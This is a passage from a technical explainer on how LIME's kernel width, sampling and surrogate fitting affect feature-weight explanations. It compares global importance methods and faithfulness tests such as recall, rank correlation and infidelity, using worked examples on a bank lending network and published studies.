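Queries whose feature values fall in the same ranges get the same explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this with a kernel ridge regression trained on wine data. They drew a second query from the same ranges as the first and found no difference between the explanations beyond random variation. The surrogate therefore gives the same output for every query in those ranges, but the model's output usually varies among them, so the surrogate must be wrong for at least some.

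One suggestion is to use more ranges or none. With LIME's option for ten ranges, samples in the query's range are closer to the query's value, but only about a tenth of the samples fall in that range. Without ranges, the interpretable feature is the number itself and the coefficient is an approximate slope, which is what most people expect a feature weight to be. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, recommends turning the ranges off for this sort of work and argues that multiplying the coefficient by the feature's value would be just as easy to read.

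### Very narrow kernels and vanishing weights

For models with interactions, changing the width can reverse the sign of a feature's weight in practice too. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a model of the wine data, with 1,000 samples per explanation and 100 repetitions at each width. One of the four features they plotted had a negative weight at some widths and a positive one at others. They call this worrying because the user would draw opposite conclusions about the feature. They advise using a large width and find the default satisfactory. A large width avoids the range where the weights change most, but it does so by making the explanation nearly global.

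Their plots show all the weights shrinking to zero as the width approaches zero, and they state this as a general result. But it doesn't fit their own formula for linear models, where the width plays no role, or the "not good" example, where the weights tend to −0.70 and −0.10. The ridge penalty probably causes the shrinkage, since their formulas omit it but their experiments include it at its default strength of 1.

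The penalty has more effect when the total weight of the samples is smaller. With quartiles, a width of 0.48 gives samples in the query's own range 75% of the weight for each feature, instead of the 27% to 29% they have by default.

| Features | Kernel width | Share of weight in the query's range | Total weight of 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 (default) | 29% | 2,600 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 75% | 62 |
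| 10 | 2.37 (default) | 27% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 75% | 0.08 |

With four features, the penalty of 1 is still small compared with the total weight of 62, and LIME would work reasonably well at this width. With ten, it overwhelms the samples and shrinks every coefficient to a few per cent of its proper size. (The query itself always adds a weight of 1, but a single point cannot determine any slope.)

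Visani shows the same effect on a model with one feature. At a small width, the ridge penalty badly distorts LIME's line, which otherwise follows the model closely. Visani argues that ridge regression is meant for noisy data, while LIME's data contain no noise because the outputs come straight from the model, and so recommends ordinary linear regression. This removes the shrinkage but leaves the shortage of samples, and the weights will vary more between runs.

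Gaudel and colleagues also used wine data, but with a random forest and the ranges turned off. At a width of 0.1, nearly all the weight fell on the query, so the surrogate could do no better than a constant and LIME returned zero for every feature. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two wines whose curves they plot, the surrogate explained at most about 60% of the variation in the model's output at any width.

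LIME can struggle to fit a narrow neighbourhood, which has been called a paradox because a smaller neighbourhood should, in principle, be easier to describe with a straight line. The difficulty arises because LIME chooses its samples without regard to the kernel's width and weights them afterwards, so a narrow kernel leaves very few samples with enough weight to affect the fit.

### Drawing samples near the decision boundary

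If giving distant samples less weight doesn't work, LIME could instead draw samples closer to the query. The package has an option to sample around the query, but according to LIME's code, this only centres the samples on it and keeps the spread that each feature has in the whole training set.

Laugel and colleagues question whether LIME should centre its samples on the query. They worked with classifiers, whose decision boundary separates the inputs assigned to one class from those assigned to the other. A refused applicant, for example, needs to know which changes would move them across the boundary, but the samples around the applicant may all be refusals.

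They first showed the problem on "half-moons", an artificial dataset of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, using a random forest as the black-box model. With only two features, they could draw the line where LIME's surrogate gives a probability of 0.5 and compare it with the forest's boundary. The lines for three queries in different parts of the data had similar slopes, although the nearby boundary ran in different directions, and in one case the line rose where the nearest part of the boundary fell. LIME had found roughly the line that best separates the two crescents as a whole.

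To measure this, they drew new points uniformly from a ball around the query and checked how well the surrogate reproduced the forest's classes there. Their score is the AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME scored lower in small balls than in large ones, so its surrogate matched the forest less well near the query it was meant to explain than over a wider region.

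Their remedy, called Local Surrogate, has three steps:

1. Search in growing spheres around the query until a point gets a different class from the model.
2. Draw samples uniformly from a ball around that border point.
3. Fit the surrogate to the model's outputs for these samples, with no kernel.

They compared it with default LIME and with a version of LIME whose width they had tuned for each dataset. All the models were random forests.

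| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The location of LIME's samples clearly matters more than their weighting. Tuning the width was almost enough on the half-moons, which have only two features, but on the four real datasets it gained at most 0.03 and made the tennis result slightly worse. Moving the samples gained 0.10 to 0.15 over default LIME on three of those datasets and 0.18 on credit.

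The score somewhat favours Local Surrogate, because it is higher when a surrogate separates the classes near the query, and Local Surrogate trains on the boundary between them. The score also measures surrogate fit rather than faithfulness, so the table doesn't prove that Local Surrogate's weights identify the right features. Visani adds that the neighbourhood's size should depend on how curved the model is there, and that a method built on class boundaries can't explain numerical predictions such as house prices.

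Centring the explanation on the nearest border point can change whom it describes. An applicant who scores just below the threshold is close to that point, so the explanation will apply to both. But for an applicant far below the threshold, the nearest border point may represent a very different person. The weights then describe what matters at the threshold, which is useful for someone planning to reapply but is little help in understanding the model's behaviour at the applicant's actual position.

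### Shrinking the perturbations

Gaudel and colleagues kept the query as the centre but changed the size of the alterations. Ordinary LIME either hides a patch of an image or leaves it alone, so even the closest altered image has lost a whole patch. Their method, s-LIME, can fade a patch partly towards black. It draws each interpretable feature's value uniformly between 1 − σ and 1, where 1 means fully visible, so with σ = 0.1 no patch fades by more than 10%. For tables, s-LIME adds a small random number with standard deviation σ to each feature and does not group feature values into ranges.

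The width σ now controls where the samples lie, and all samples count equally. If the model is smooth at the query, the surrogate's coefficients approach the model's gradient (its slopes) there as σ approaches zero, whereas ordinary LIME fails in the same limit.

They tested s-LIME and LIME on models whose important features they knew. For each combination of dataset and model, they chose the width that gave each method its best average R². On Compas, a dataset about reoffending, s-LIME found all the features used by a logistic regression, while LIME found 52%. On a diabetes dataset, s-LIME found 100% and LIME found 88%. They also tested both methods on a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on Compas, for which the true features were unknown. The R² was 0.79 for s-LIME and 0.31 for LIME.

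The R² comparison is weaker evidence than the recovery of known features, because each method's score comes from its own samples and any smooth model is nearly linear in a small enough region. But a logistic regression relies on the same features for every query, so these results show that s-LIME fixes a fault in LIME but don't show that local weights are better than global ones.

The advantage disappeared on decision trees, where both methods found about 65% of the important features for Compas and about 95% for diabetes. A tree's output is constant within each region and jumps at the edges, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. With a small σ, s-LIME correctly gives this zero slope, but the resulting explanation is uninformative. Random forests have the same problem, and tree-based models are common for tabular data. Gaudel and colleagues suggest using a larger σ or a rule-based explanation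 in such cases. They also note that s-LIME can't handle text, because a word can't be partly removed.

### Choosing and reporting a width

No single width suits every query. Kopper trained a random forest on a wave-shaped relationship and explained a prediction on a falling stretch of the curve. A width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, which matched the curve at that point. A width of 2 gave +0.64, roughly the trend of the whole dataset. In a second simulation, a feature had a slope of 5 below a threshold and 0 above it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the right local slope, smaller ones gave erratic results, and larger ones moved the estimate towards the average slope of 2.5. The range of usable widths narrowed as the relationships became more complicated.

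Kopper concludes that users should take the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable. This rule was hard to apply to real data. For a random forest that predicted daily bicycle rentals in Washington, Kopper recorded which three features LIME selected at widths from almost 0 to 20. For one day, the local explanation was stable at widths between 0.5 and 1 and consisted of temperature, wind speed and the weather. Several other days had no such interval, and their explanations went straight from erratic to global as the width increased.

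Visani's OptiLIME procedure instead lets the user set a required R² and searches for the largest width that reaches it, because wider kernels give steadier weights. On a survival model trained on US health data, with a required R² of 0.9, it chose different widths for two patients. An extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the patient aged 65 and by 0.79 for the one aged 49. The search took about two minutes per patient on a laptop.

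Both rules depend on a threshold that the user has to pick, and R² is an imperfect guide. Gaudel and colleagues support using R² because, in their tests, the width with the best R² was also the one at which explanations covered the most truly important features. The best width could differ greatly between queries, and was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three examples explained with s-LIME on one deep network. But Kopper warns that a tiny neighbourhood can produce an excellent fit because it contains little more than the query, so a good R² should be accompanied by a reasonable effective sample size.

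Trying many widths takes little extra computation because the width in standard LIME affects only the sample weights, not the samples themselves. A user can score 5,000 samples with the black-box model once, then refit the surrogate at twenty widths. If the main features keep their signs and order from the default width down to the narrowest one with enough effective samples, the choice of width matters little for that query. If the signs or order change, there is an interaction that no single set of feature weights can describe, and the user should report both results.

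In settings such as lending, the rule for choosing a width should be fixed before anyone sees the explanations, because a lender who can choose the width for each applicant can also, within limits, choose the reasons given in the notice.

A published LIME explanation should come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce the neighbourhood:

- the kernel width as a number, along with the kernel's formula, because the 2016 paper and the code define it differently;
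- the distance measure, and whether LIME divided the features into ranges;
- the number of samples, the effective sample size and the strength of the ridge penalty;
- the weighted R² and the interval of widths over which the main weights keep their signs.

The effect of the kernel width can also depend on the software version. Kopper found that the R version of LIME, as of July 2019, did not apply the kernel when the user chose Gower distance, a measure for tables that mix numbers and categories. In that case, changing the width had no effect on the explanation.

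## How to compute global feature weights for the same model

A fair test of LIME needs a set of global feature weights for the same black-box model. Some methods for computing these weights measure how far a feature moves the model's output, while others measure how much the model's accuracy depends on the feature. The two kinds of method can rank the same features differently, even for a model as simple as f = 3·x1 + x2.

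### Setting a feature to zero

Sensitivity, one of the measures in the early Korean twin-systems, replaces a feature with zero in every training record and averages the change in the output. Keane and Kenny describe the calculation in words, which amount to this formula:

Sᵢ = (1/n) Σ |P⁰ − Pⁱ|

P⁰ is the model's normal output for a record, Pⁱ is its output with feature i set to zero, and n is the number of training records. With four records, the calculation for f = 3·x1 + x2 is short:

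| Record (x1, x2) | Output | Change with x1 = 0 | Change with x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 2 |

The weights are 1.5 for x1 and 2 for x2. Feature x2 ranks first even though a one-unit change in x1 moves the output three times as far as the same change in x2. This is because the values of x2 are larger, so setting them to zero changes the output more.

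The order of the features depends on using zero as the baseline. If the calculation replaces each feature with its average (0.5 for x1 and 2 for x2), the weights become 1.5 and 1, and x1 comes first. In the bank's data, zero missed payments is a perfect record, and applicants with no missed payments add nothing to that feature's weight. But almost no loan applicant has an income of zero. Many practitioners rescale each column to an average of zero before training, so setting a feature to zero then sets it to its average.

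The averages also hide differences between records. In the third record, x1 contributes the whole output of 3 and x2 contributes nothing, yet the global weights rank x2 first. Local slopes would not show this either, because they are 3 and 1 for every record. The records differ in each feature's contribution, which is its slope times its value.

Sensitivity also loses the direction of an effect. The model f = 3·x1 − x2 has the same weights, 1.5 and 2.

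### Shifting a feature up and down

Perturbation makes smaller changes. It shifts a feature up and then down by a fixed percentage, adds the absolute values of the two changes in output, and averages the sums over the training data. Without the absolute values, the two changes would cancel in any linear model. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane used 20%, which earlier work had suggested as the best range.

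If the shift is 20% of the feature's value, the weights in the example are 0.6 for x1 and 0.8 for x2. Each weight is 0.4 times the sensitivity, so the features rank in the same order. The two methods can rank features differently when the model is curved, because a 20% shift stays close to the real record, while setting a feature to zero may cross most of its range.

A percentage shift does not suit every feature or model. In a yes-or-no column, a 20% shift turns 1 into 0.8 or 1.2, which has no meaning, and leaves 0 unchanged. In a model built from decision trees, the output changes only if the shift crosses one of the trees' thresholds.

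### Multiplying a network's own weights

Sensitivity and perturbation need only the model's outputs. Olden and Jackson's connection weights instead require access to the inside of a neural network. For a network with one hidden layer, the weight of input i for output j is

Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ Wᵢₖ · Wₖⱼ

where Wᵢₖ is the network's weight from input i to hidden neuron k, and Wₖⱼ is its weight from that neuron to the output. Each product follows one path through the network, and the sum runs over all the hidden neurons. A network that computes 3·x1 + x2 in one hidden neuron and passes the result on unchanged has connection weights of 3 and 1.

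Olden and Jackson proposed the method as a possible improvement on Garson's algorithm, which uses the absolute values of the weights. Keeping the signs shows the direction of an effect and lets opposing paths cancel, but sometimes they cancel when they should not. Many networks use hidden neurons that output zero when their input is negative. Two such neurons can compute the absolute value of x1 if one receives x1, the other receives −x1, and the output adds their results. The connection weight of x1 is then 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0, although x1 alone determines the output. The method fails here because it counts both paths, but at most one is active for any given record.

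The method was not designed for networks with a SoftMax output, a final layer that turns scores into probabilities for several classes. Kenny and Keane therefore used it on only four of their seven datasets. Their retriever takes the absolute value of every global weight before computing distances, so a twin-system discards the sign even when the method provides one.

### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance measures accuracy. It shuffles one column of the data, so that each record gets another record's value for that feature, and checks how much worse the predictions become. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) traces the method to Breiman's work on random forests and gives this formula:

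φⱼ = s − (1/K) Σ R²ₖ

Here, s is the model's R² on the original data, measured against the true outcomes, and R²ₖ is the R² after the k-th of K shuffles of feature j. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) instead uses the ratio of the expected loss with the feature scrambled to the original loss. A ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means scrambling leaves it unchanged.

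Because permutation importance compares predictions with true outcomes, it can miss features that the model uses. Suppose the true outcome for the four records is 3·x1, so the model is wrong to use x2. The model's errors are then the values of x2, and shuffling them changes their order but not their average square. The permutation importance of x2 is therefore exactly zero, although its sensitivity is 2. For the bank, permutation importance measures which features help to predict repayment, but a refused applicant wants to know which features the network used. The bank can get closer to an answer by comparing the predictions made after shuffling with the network's original outputs instead of the true outcomes.

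With this change, the average drop in R² for the four records is 3.6 for x1 and 3.2 for x2. Drops above 1 are possible because R² is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The drops are this large because x1 and x2 tend to move in opposite directions in the data, and shuffling removes this relationship. For example, shuffling can create the record (1, 4), for which the model returns 7, although no original output is above 5.

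Shuffled data can therefore be as implausible as LIME's samples. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) warns that this makes permutation importance inaccurate when features are strongly correlated, and suggests drawing replacement values that fit the record's other features. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds that a feature keeps its importance even when another nearly duplicates it, because shuffling only one of the two creates a mismatched pair. Drawing values that fit the other features has the opposite effect. If debt and monthly repayments are almost proportional, the replacement debt will be close to the original, so debt will look unimportant even if the network relies on it.

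### Fitting one linear model to all the data

A global linear surrogate is a single linear formula that imitates the black-box model over the whole dataset. The user records the model's output for every record and chooses the intercept b and weights wⱼ that minimise

Σ (f(x) − b − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)²

For the four records, this gives 3 and 1 exactly, and the coefficients keep their signs.

| Method | Weights of x1 and x2 | Describes | Keeps a sign | Needs |
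|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.5 and 2 | Output | No | Records, model outputs |
| Perturbation (20% of value) | 0.6 and 0.8 | Output | No | Records, model outputs |
| Connection weights | 3 and 1 | Output | Yes | The network's internal weights |
| Permutation importance | 3.6 and 3.2, against the model's own outputs | Accuracy, in its usual form | No | Records, model outputs, true outcomes |
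| Global linear surrogate | 3 and 1 | Output | Yes | Records, model outputs |

A global surrogate can have a low average error and still be inaccurate for many individual cases. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, fitted one sparse linear model to a neural network trained on Adult, a census dataset. The linear model's error was within their tolerance for only about 60% of the data points. On new data, however, its average error was lower than that of a full set of local models, in which each new point was given the local model of its nearest training point.

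### Pooling LIME's explanations

Global weights can also come from LIME itself, by explaining many records and combining the results. Ribeiro and colleagues' *submodular pick* does this as a step towards choosing a few explanations to show to a user. It starts from a table W with one row per explanation and one column per feature, where Wᵢⱼ is the absolute weight of feature j in explanation i. For text, the global importance of a feature is

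Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The algorithm then picks explanations one at a time, choosing the one that adds the most importance from features not yet shown. Suppose explanation A gives "host" a weight of 0.40 and "god" 0.09, B gives only "host" 0.50, and C gives only "faith" 0.04. The importances are 0.95 for "host", 0.30 for "god" and 0.20 for "faith". The algorithm picks A first and then C, since B would only show "host" again. This greedy procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total importance.

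Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick by asking people recruited online to judge which of two newsgroup classifiers would do better on new text. Those who saw explanations chosen by submodular pick judged more accurately than those who saw randomly chosen ones. This supports using submodular pick to choose examples, but it doesn't show that the importance scores are accurate global weights.

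van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, object that the formula favours common words. If "the" has a weight of 0.01 in 900 reviews and "refund" has a weight of 0.30 in 20, their importances are 3.0 and 2.4. The square root doesn't affect this order, because it only narrows the gap. Dividing the sum by the number of explanations that use the word gives 0.01 and 0.30 instead. But averaging has a drawback too, since a word that matters a great deal for one class loses importance if it also appears in documents of other classes.

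Van der Linden and colleagues' other proposal multiplies LIME's importance by a factor that is close to 1 when a word's weights are concentrated in one class and close to 0 when they are spread over many. On two text classification tasks, they found that LIME's own importance score did not reliably represent the model's global behaviour and that their alternatives represented it better. The square-root formula is still used. *L2GTX* (2026), for example, applies it to patterns in time series.

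*NormLime* (2019) also averages absolute weights over the explanations that use a feature, but counts an explanation more when the feature makes up a larger share of it. Many software tools take the mean absolute weight over the training data. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues call the results "makeshift global feature attributions" in *Summarize with Caution* (2022), because local methods were not designed to give a global view. All of these methods discard the sign of the weights, but averaging signed weights would let opposite effects cancel, as in f = x1·x2.

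A few sets of weights may summarize the model better than one. Seppäläinen and colleagues selected a handful of local models and assigned each record to the one that fitted it best. On several datasets, five local models reproduced the black-box model's outputs at least as accurately as 500 did. *Regional Explanations* (2026) starts from global methods, which have stronger statistical theory behind them than LIME. It divides the inputs into regions, computes global importance within each, and gives each record the values for its region.

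### Do pooled weights recover the model's own?

Logistic regression is a useful test case because its coefficients are known. Zokaitytė (2025) trained logistic regression models on three datasets for a master's thesis on pooling LIME explanations, *Agreguoto LIME pritaikymo globaliam klasifikavimo modelių paaiškinamumui tyrimas*. Zokaitytė explained between 1,000 and 10,000 records per model, using LIME's default kernel width and 500 samples per explanation, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

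The table shows the results for averaged absolute weights. Overlap is the number of features that two runs' top-ten lists share, divided by the number that appear in either list. The last column compares the order of the pooled weights with the order of the model's coefficients, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Dataset | Features | Average R² of LIME's surrogates | Overlap, single explanations | Overlap, pooled weights | Rank correlation with coefficients |
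|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 21 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Credit risk | 35 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

Recovery was almost perfect on the diabetes data and poor on the forest cover data. Surrogate fit did not predict recovery, since the diabetes explanations had the best recovery despite the lowest R². Giving more weight to explanations with a high R² hardly changed the correlations.

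Pooling made the forest-cover weights much more stable but not necessarily accurate. Averaging over thousands of explanations removes random variation between runs, but not errors that LIME makes in the same direction each time. One likely source of error is that 44 of the 54 forest features are yes-or-no columns, such as soil types, and some of them are rare. If a soil type occurs in one record out of a thousand, LIME will switch it on an average of 0.5 times in 500 samples, which is too few to estimate its effect. The coefficients are also an imperfect standard, because a rare soil type can have a large coefficient but affect few predictions.

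A second test, which does not use the coefficients, also casts doubt on the forest-cover result. Zokaitytė replaced features with their averages, highest-ranked first, and tracked the loss of accuracy. For the logistic regressions on forest cover and credit risk, replacing features in random order reduced accuracy slightly more than following the pooled weights. Following the pooled weights reduced accuracy more than random order for the diabetes regression and for all three models built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

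### What each method costs

As with LIME, most of the cost comes from calls to the black-box model, although connection weights need none. For the bank's network, with four features and 10,000 past applications, the numbers are:

| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Connection weights | 0 |
| Global linear surrogate | 10,000 |
| Sensitivity | 50,000 |
| Perturbation | 90,000 |
| Permutation importance, 10 shuffles | 410,000 |
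| Pooled LIME, 500 explanations | 2.5 million |
| Pooled LIME, all applications | 50 million |
| LIME, one query | 5,000 |

Sensitivity takes as many model calls as ten LIME explanations, but the bank can then reuse the weights for every applicant without further calls. Estimating the weights from 1,000 applications instead would take 5,000 calls, the same as one LIME explanation. The global methods, except connection weights and the linear surrogate, need more calls as the number of features grows, whereas LIME's default number of samples stays the same. With 1,000 features, sensitivity would need about 10 million calls on the full data.

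Pooled LIME requires by far the most computation of any way to get global weights, and *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* identifies this as the main obstacle to pooling. Explaining every record may be unnecessary, though. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that a random sample of a few hundred local models was enough to select a good small set.

Global weights also shorten the wait for users. Kenny and Keane reported that their twin-systems took up to 30 seconds on a laptop to compute the local weights for a new query, using a method other than LIME, and less than 0.05 seconds to find similar cases. With global weights, the system only has to run the search for each query. However, the bank has to recompute the global weights whenever it retrains the network, while LIME always queries the current version.

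## How to test whether feature weights are faithful

The bank has to decide whether to trust LIME's weights or the global weights for the same network. Researchers can't read the correct weights off a black-box model, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They measure how well the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs, try the method on models whose workings they know, or remove the top-ranked features and see how much the output changes. For twin-systems, they can also use the agreement score, which measures how often a retriever using the weights makes the same prediction as the network.

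### Surrogate fit

The LIME package computes a weighted R² for every explanation, so this test needs no extra computation. A low value is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the weights are wrong, since Zokaitytė's pooled weights came closest to the model's coefficients on the dataset with the lowest average R².

A high weighted R² does not show that every feature's weight is faithful. In the "not good" example, the surrogate has a weighted R² of 0.84 and gives "good" a weight of +0.07, although deleting "good" alone raises the output from 0.2 to 0.3. Most of the variation in the outputs comes from "not", so a surrogate with a roughly correct weight for "not" can fit well even if its weight for "good" is wrong. Leaving "good" out of the formula only lowers R² to 0.83. Giving it a weight of −0.1, its actual effect in this text, lowers R² to 0.76, so choosing the surrogate with the best fit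 would give "good" the wrong sign.

Whether +0.07 is really an error depends on the question. A measure called infidelity makes this explicit. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it, infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the weights predict and the change that actually occurs, over some chosen set of alterations to the query:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

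For "not good", there are three possible deletions:

| Deleted | Actual change | Predicted by LIME's weights (−0.53, +0.07) | Predicted by single-deletion weights (−0.7, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | +0.7 | +0.53 | +0.7 |
| "good" | +0.1 | −0.07 | +0.1 |
| both | +0.3 | +0.47 | +0.8 |

If only single deletions count, the weights −0.7 and −0.1 have an infidelity of zero, and LIME's weights have an infidelity of 0.028. If all three deletions count equally, LIME's infidelity is still 0.028, which is the lowest possible for any pair of weights, but the single-deletion weights now have an infidelity of 0.083. Least squares gives the best weights for any fixed choice of alterations, but those weights change with the choice.

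Someone who wants to know why a particular text scored low, or what would happen if they cut one word, needs to know the effect of deleting a single word. Similarly, a refused applicant who can pay off some debt but can't change anything else needs to know the effect of that one change. A developer looking for words that the model handles badly may prefer each word's average effect over several versions of the text, because a word with little effect in one text may have a large effect in a similar one.

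LIME can achieve a good fit partly by being wrong at the query itself. For "not good", the surrogate outputs 0.256, while the model outputs 0.2. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* compares LIME with methods that force the surrogate to match the model exactly at the query. LIME sometimes has a lower average error, which the paper's measurements attribute to the lack of this constraint. Adding the constraint to the "not good" example lowers R² from 0.84 to 0.82, but the new weights, −0.575 and +0.025, are both closer to the effects of deleting each word alone.

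With that constraint, a good fit limits how much the network's scores for similar applicants can differ on average. Take a refused applicant and everyone in the neighbourhood who gets the same score as the applicant from the surrogate. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* defines the relevance error, up to a constant factor, as the average squared difference between the network's scores for this group and its score for the applicant. For a surrogate with k features, this error is at most (1 + e^(−c))^k times the surrogate's average error over the neighbourhood, where c sets how tightly the samples cluster around the query. With six features, the factor is 6.6 for c = 1, when each feature differs from the query's in 27% of samples, and 1.3 for c = 3, when each differs in 5%. However, a good fit doesn't guarantee that the network uses the features the surrogate names.

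The result also depends on which inputs the test includes. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, point out that local linear methods often don't specify the region where their approximation holds, so a user can't tell whether one applicant's explanation applies to another. They propose measuring consistency, the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. If 100 applicants share an explanation and the network refuses 80 of them, consistency is 0.8 for the refused applicants, 0.2 for the accepted ones and 0.68 on average. The value changes with the population. In their example, an animal recogniser's explanations ignore marsupials, which matters little in North America but a great deal in Australia.

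LIME isn't perfectly consistent, because inputs with the same interpretable features can get different predictions. SHAP is a popular method that uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. It is perfectly consistent, because its weights always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so identical explanations imply identical outputs. But consistency doesn't measure whether the weights belong to the right features, since an explanation that merely repeated the output would also be perfectly consistent.

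Directly testing whether a surrogate's good fit means its feature weights are faithful requires models whose true feature contributions are known. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) ranked LIME, SHAP and other methods by how accurately their feature contributions added up to the model's output, and again by how close those contributions were to the true ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 1.0 for a neural network trained on the Compas data, but 0.2 for an additive model of credit data. A method that predicts the output well may therefore be among the less faithful.

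### Recovering the features a model uses

The original faithfulness experiment for LIME used classifiers that people can read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to label product reviews as positive or negative, using one collection of 2,000 book reviews and another of 2,000 DVD reviews. They restricted each classifier to at most ten features for any one review. For the 400 test reviews in each collection, they could then list the features the classifier used and measure recall, the share of those features that appeared in a ten-feature explanation.

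They compared LIME with three other procedures:

- Random selection picks ten features by chance.
- Greedy removal deletes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the prediction changes or it has deleted ten words.
- The Parzen-window method first approximates the classifier everywhere with a smooth function built from all the data, then explains a review by the slopes of that function at that point.

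LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both collections. The Parzen method had low recall, probably because a smooth function poorly approximates a classifier with so many input features. Greedy removal did about as well as the Parzen method on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where changing one word often has no effect. For example, if a tree labels a review negative when it contains "refund" or "broken", deleting either word from a review that contains both doesn't change the label.

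This is good evidence that LIME can pick out relevant words from a long list. But the test was lenient, because an explanation always had room for every feature the classifier could have used. If the classifier relied on four words, an explanation with those four and six irrelevant ones still had perfect recall. Recall also ignores the order, size and sign of the weights.

The experiment also didn't include a single set of global feature weights. The Parzen method approximates the classifier globally, but its slopes differ between reviews. For the logistic regressions, the model's own coefficients, limited to the words in the review, would have reached 100%. The 90% figure therefore supports LIME against three weaker procedures but doesn't show that local weights are better than global ones.

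### Finding the right features and sizing them correctly

An explanation can name all the right features and still mislead by giving them the wrong weights. Suppose the bank's network were a sum, and its true contributions for one applicant were −2.0 for debt, −1.0 for missed payments, +0.5 for income and 0 for years in the job. The table shows scores for three faulty explanations. Rank correlation compares the order of the absolute weights. Cosine distance compares the direction of the explanation's list of weights with that of the true list, and is 0 if they have the same direction, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite. Euclidean distance also counts errors in size.

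| Explanation | Debt | Missed payments | Income | Years in job | Recall | Rank correlation | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights a fifth of their true size | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Sizes of debt and income swapped | −0.5 | −1.0 | +2.0 | 0 | 100% | 0.2 | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| Sign of debt reversed | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1.52 | 4.0 |

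Recall detects no error in any of them. The rank correlation doesn't detect the reversed sign, which is the worst mistake for the applicant because it suggests borrowing more. The shrunken weights in the first row would do no harm in a notice that lists the main reasons in order, but they would badly underestimate the effect of paying off debt.

Two studies of LIME on simple models used rank correlation as their main measure. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) used 20 classification datasets. *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) added 20 regression datasets to those 20. Both studies defined a feature's true score as its coefficient times its value, w·x. For classifiers, they used LIME to explain the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the log odds of a logistic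 regression are a sum of such terms. The log odds of naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, are a similar sum.

They also tested SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces one feature of the query with the values of other records and averages the change in output. LIME and SHAP used 5,000 samples per explanation. The table gives the average rank correlations with the true scores:

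| Model | LIME, 2021 | LIME, 2023 | SHAP, 2023 | Local permutation importance, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | not tested | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.497 | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.552 | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP pass their check on linear regression but often fail it on the two classifiers. They advise against relying on either method for high-stakes classification. They suggest that the failures may occur because the classifiers have more complex decision boundaries, or because linear surrogates are unsuitable for probabilities. Neither explanation fits the logistic regressions, because their decision boundaries are linear and LIME was explaining their log odds, which are as linear as the output of a linear regression.

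The type of data separates the good results from the bad ones much better. In the 2023 study, LIME's average for logistic regression was 0.84 on the six classification datasets with only numerical features, close to its score on linear regression. On the other 14 datasets, which include categorical features such as occupation, it was 0.01. The overall drop since the 2021 study also came entirely from those 14, where the average had been 0.39. On the numerical datasets, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.84. The 2023 study tried more settings when tuning the classifiers and explained the predicted class rather than a fixed one, but neither change obviously accounts for so large a drop.

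The definition of the true score may cause part of the trouble with categorical features. The classifiers receive each categorical feature as a set of yes-or-no columns, with 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. The true score, w·x, is therefore zero for every category that does not apply. LIME, however, compares records that share the query's value with records that don't, so it can give "not self-employed" a large weight.

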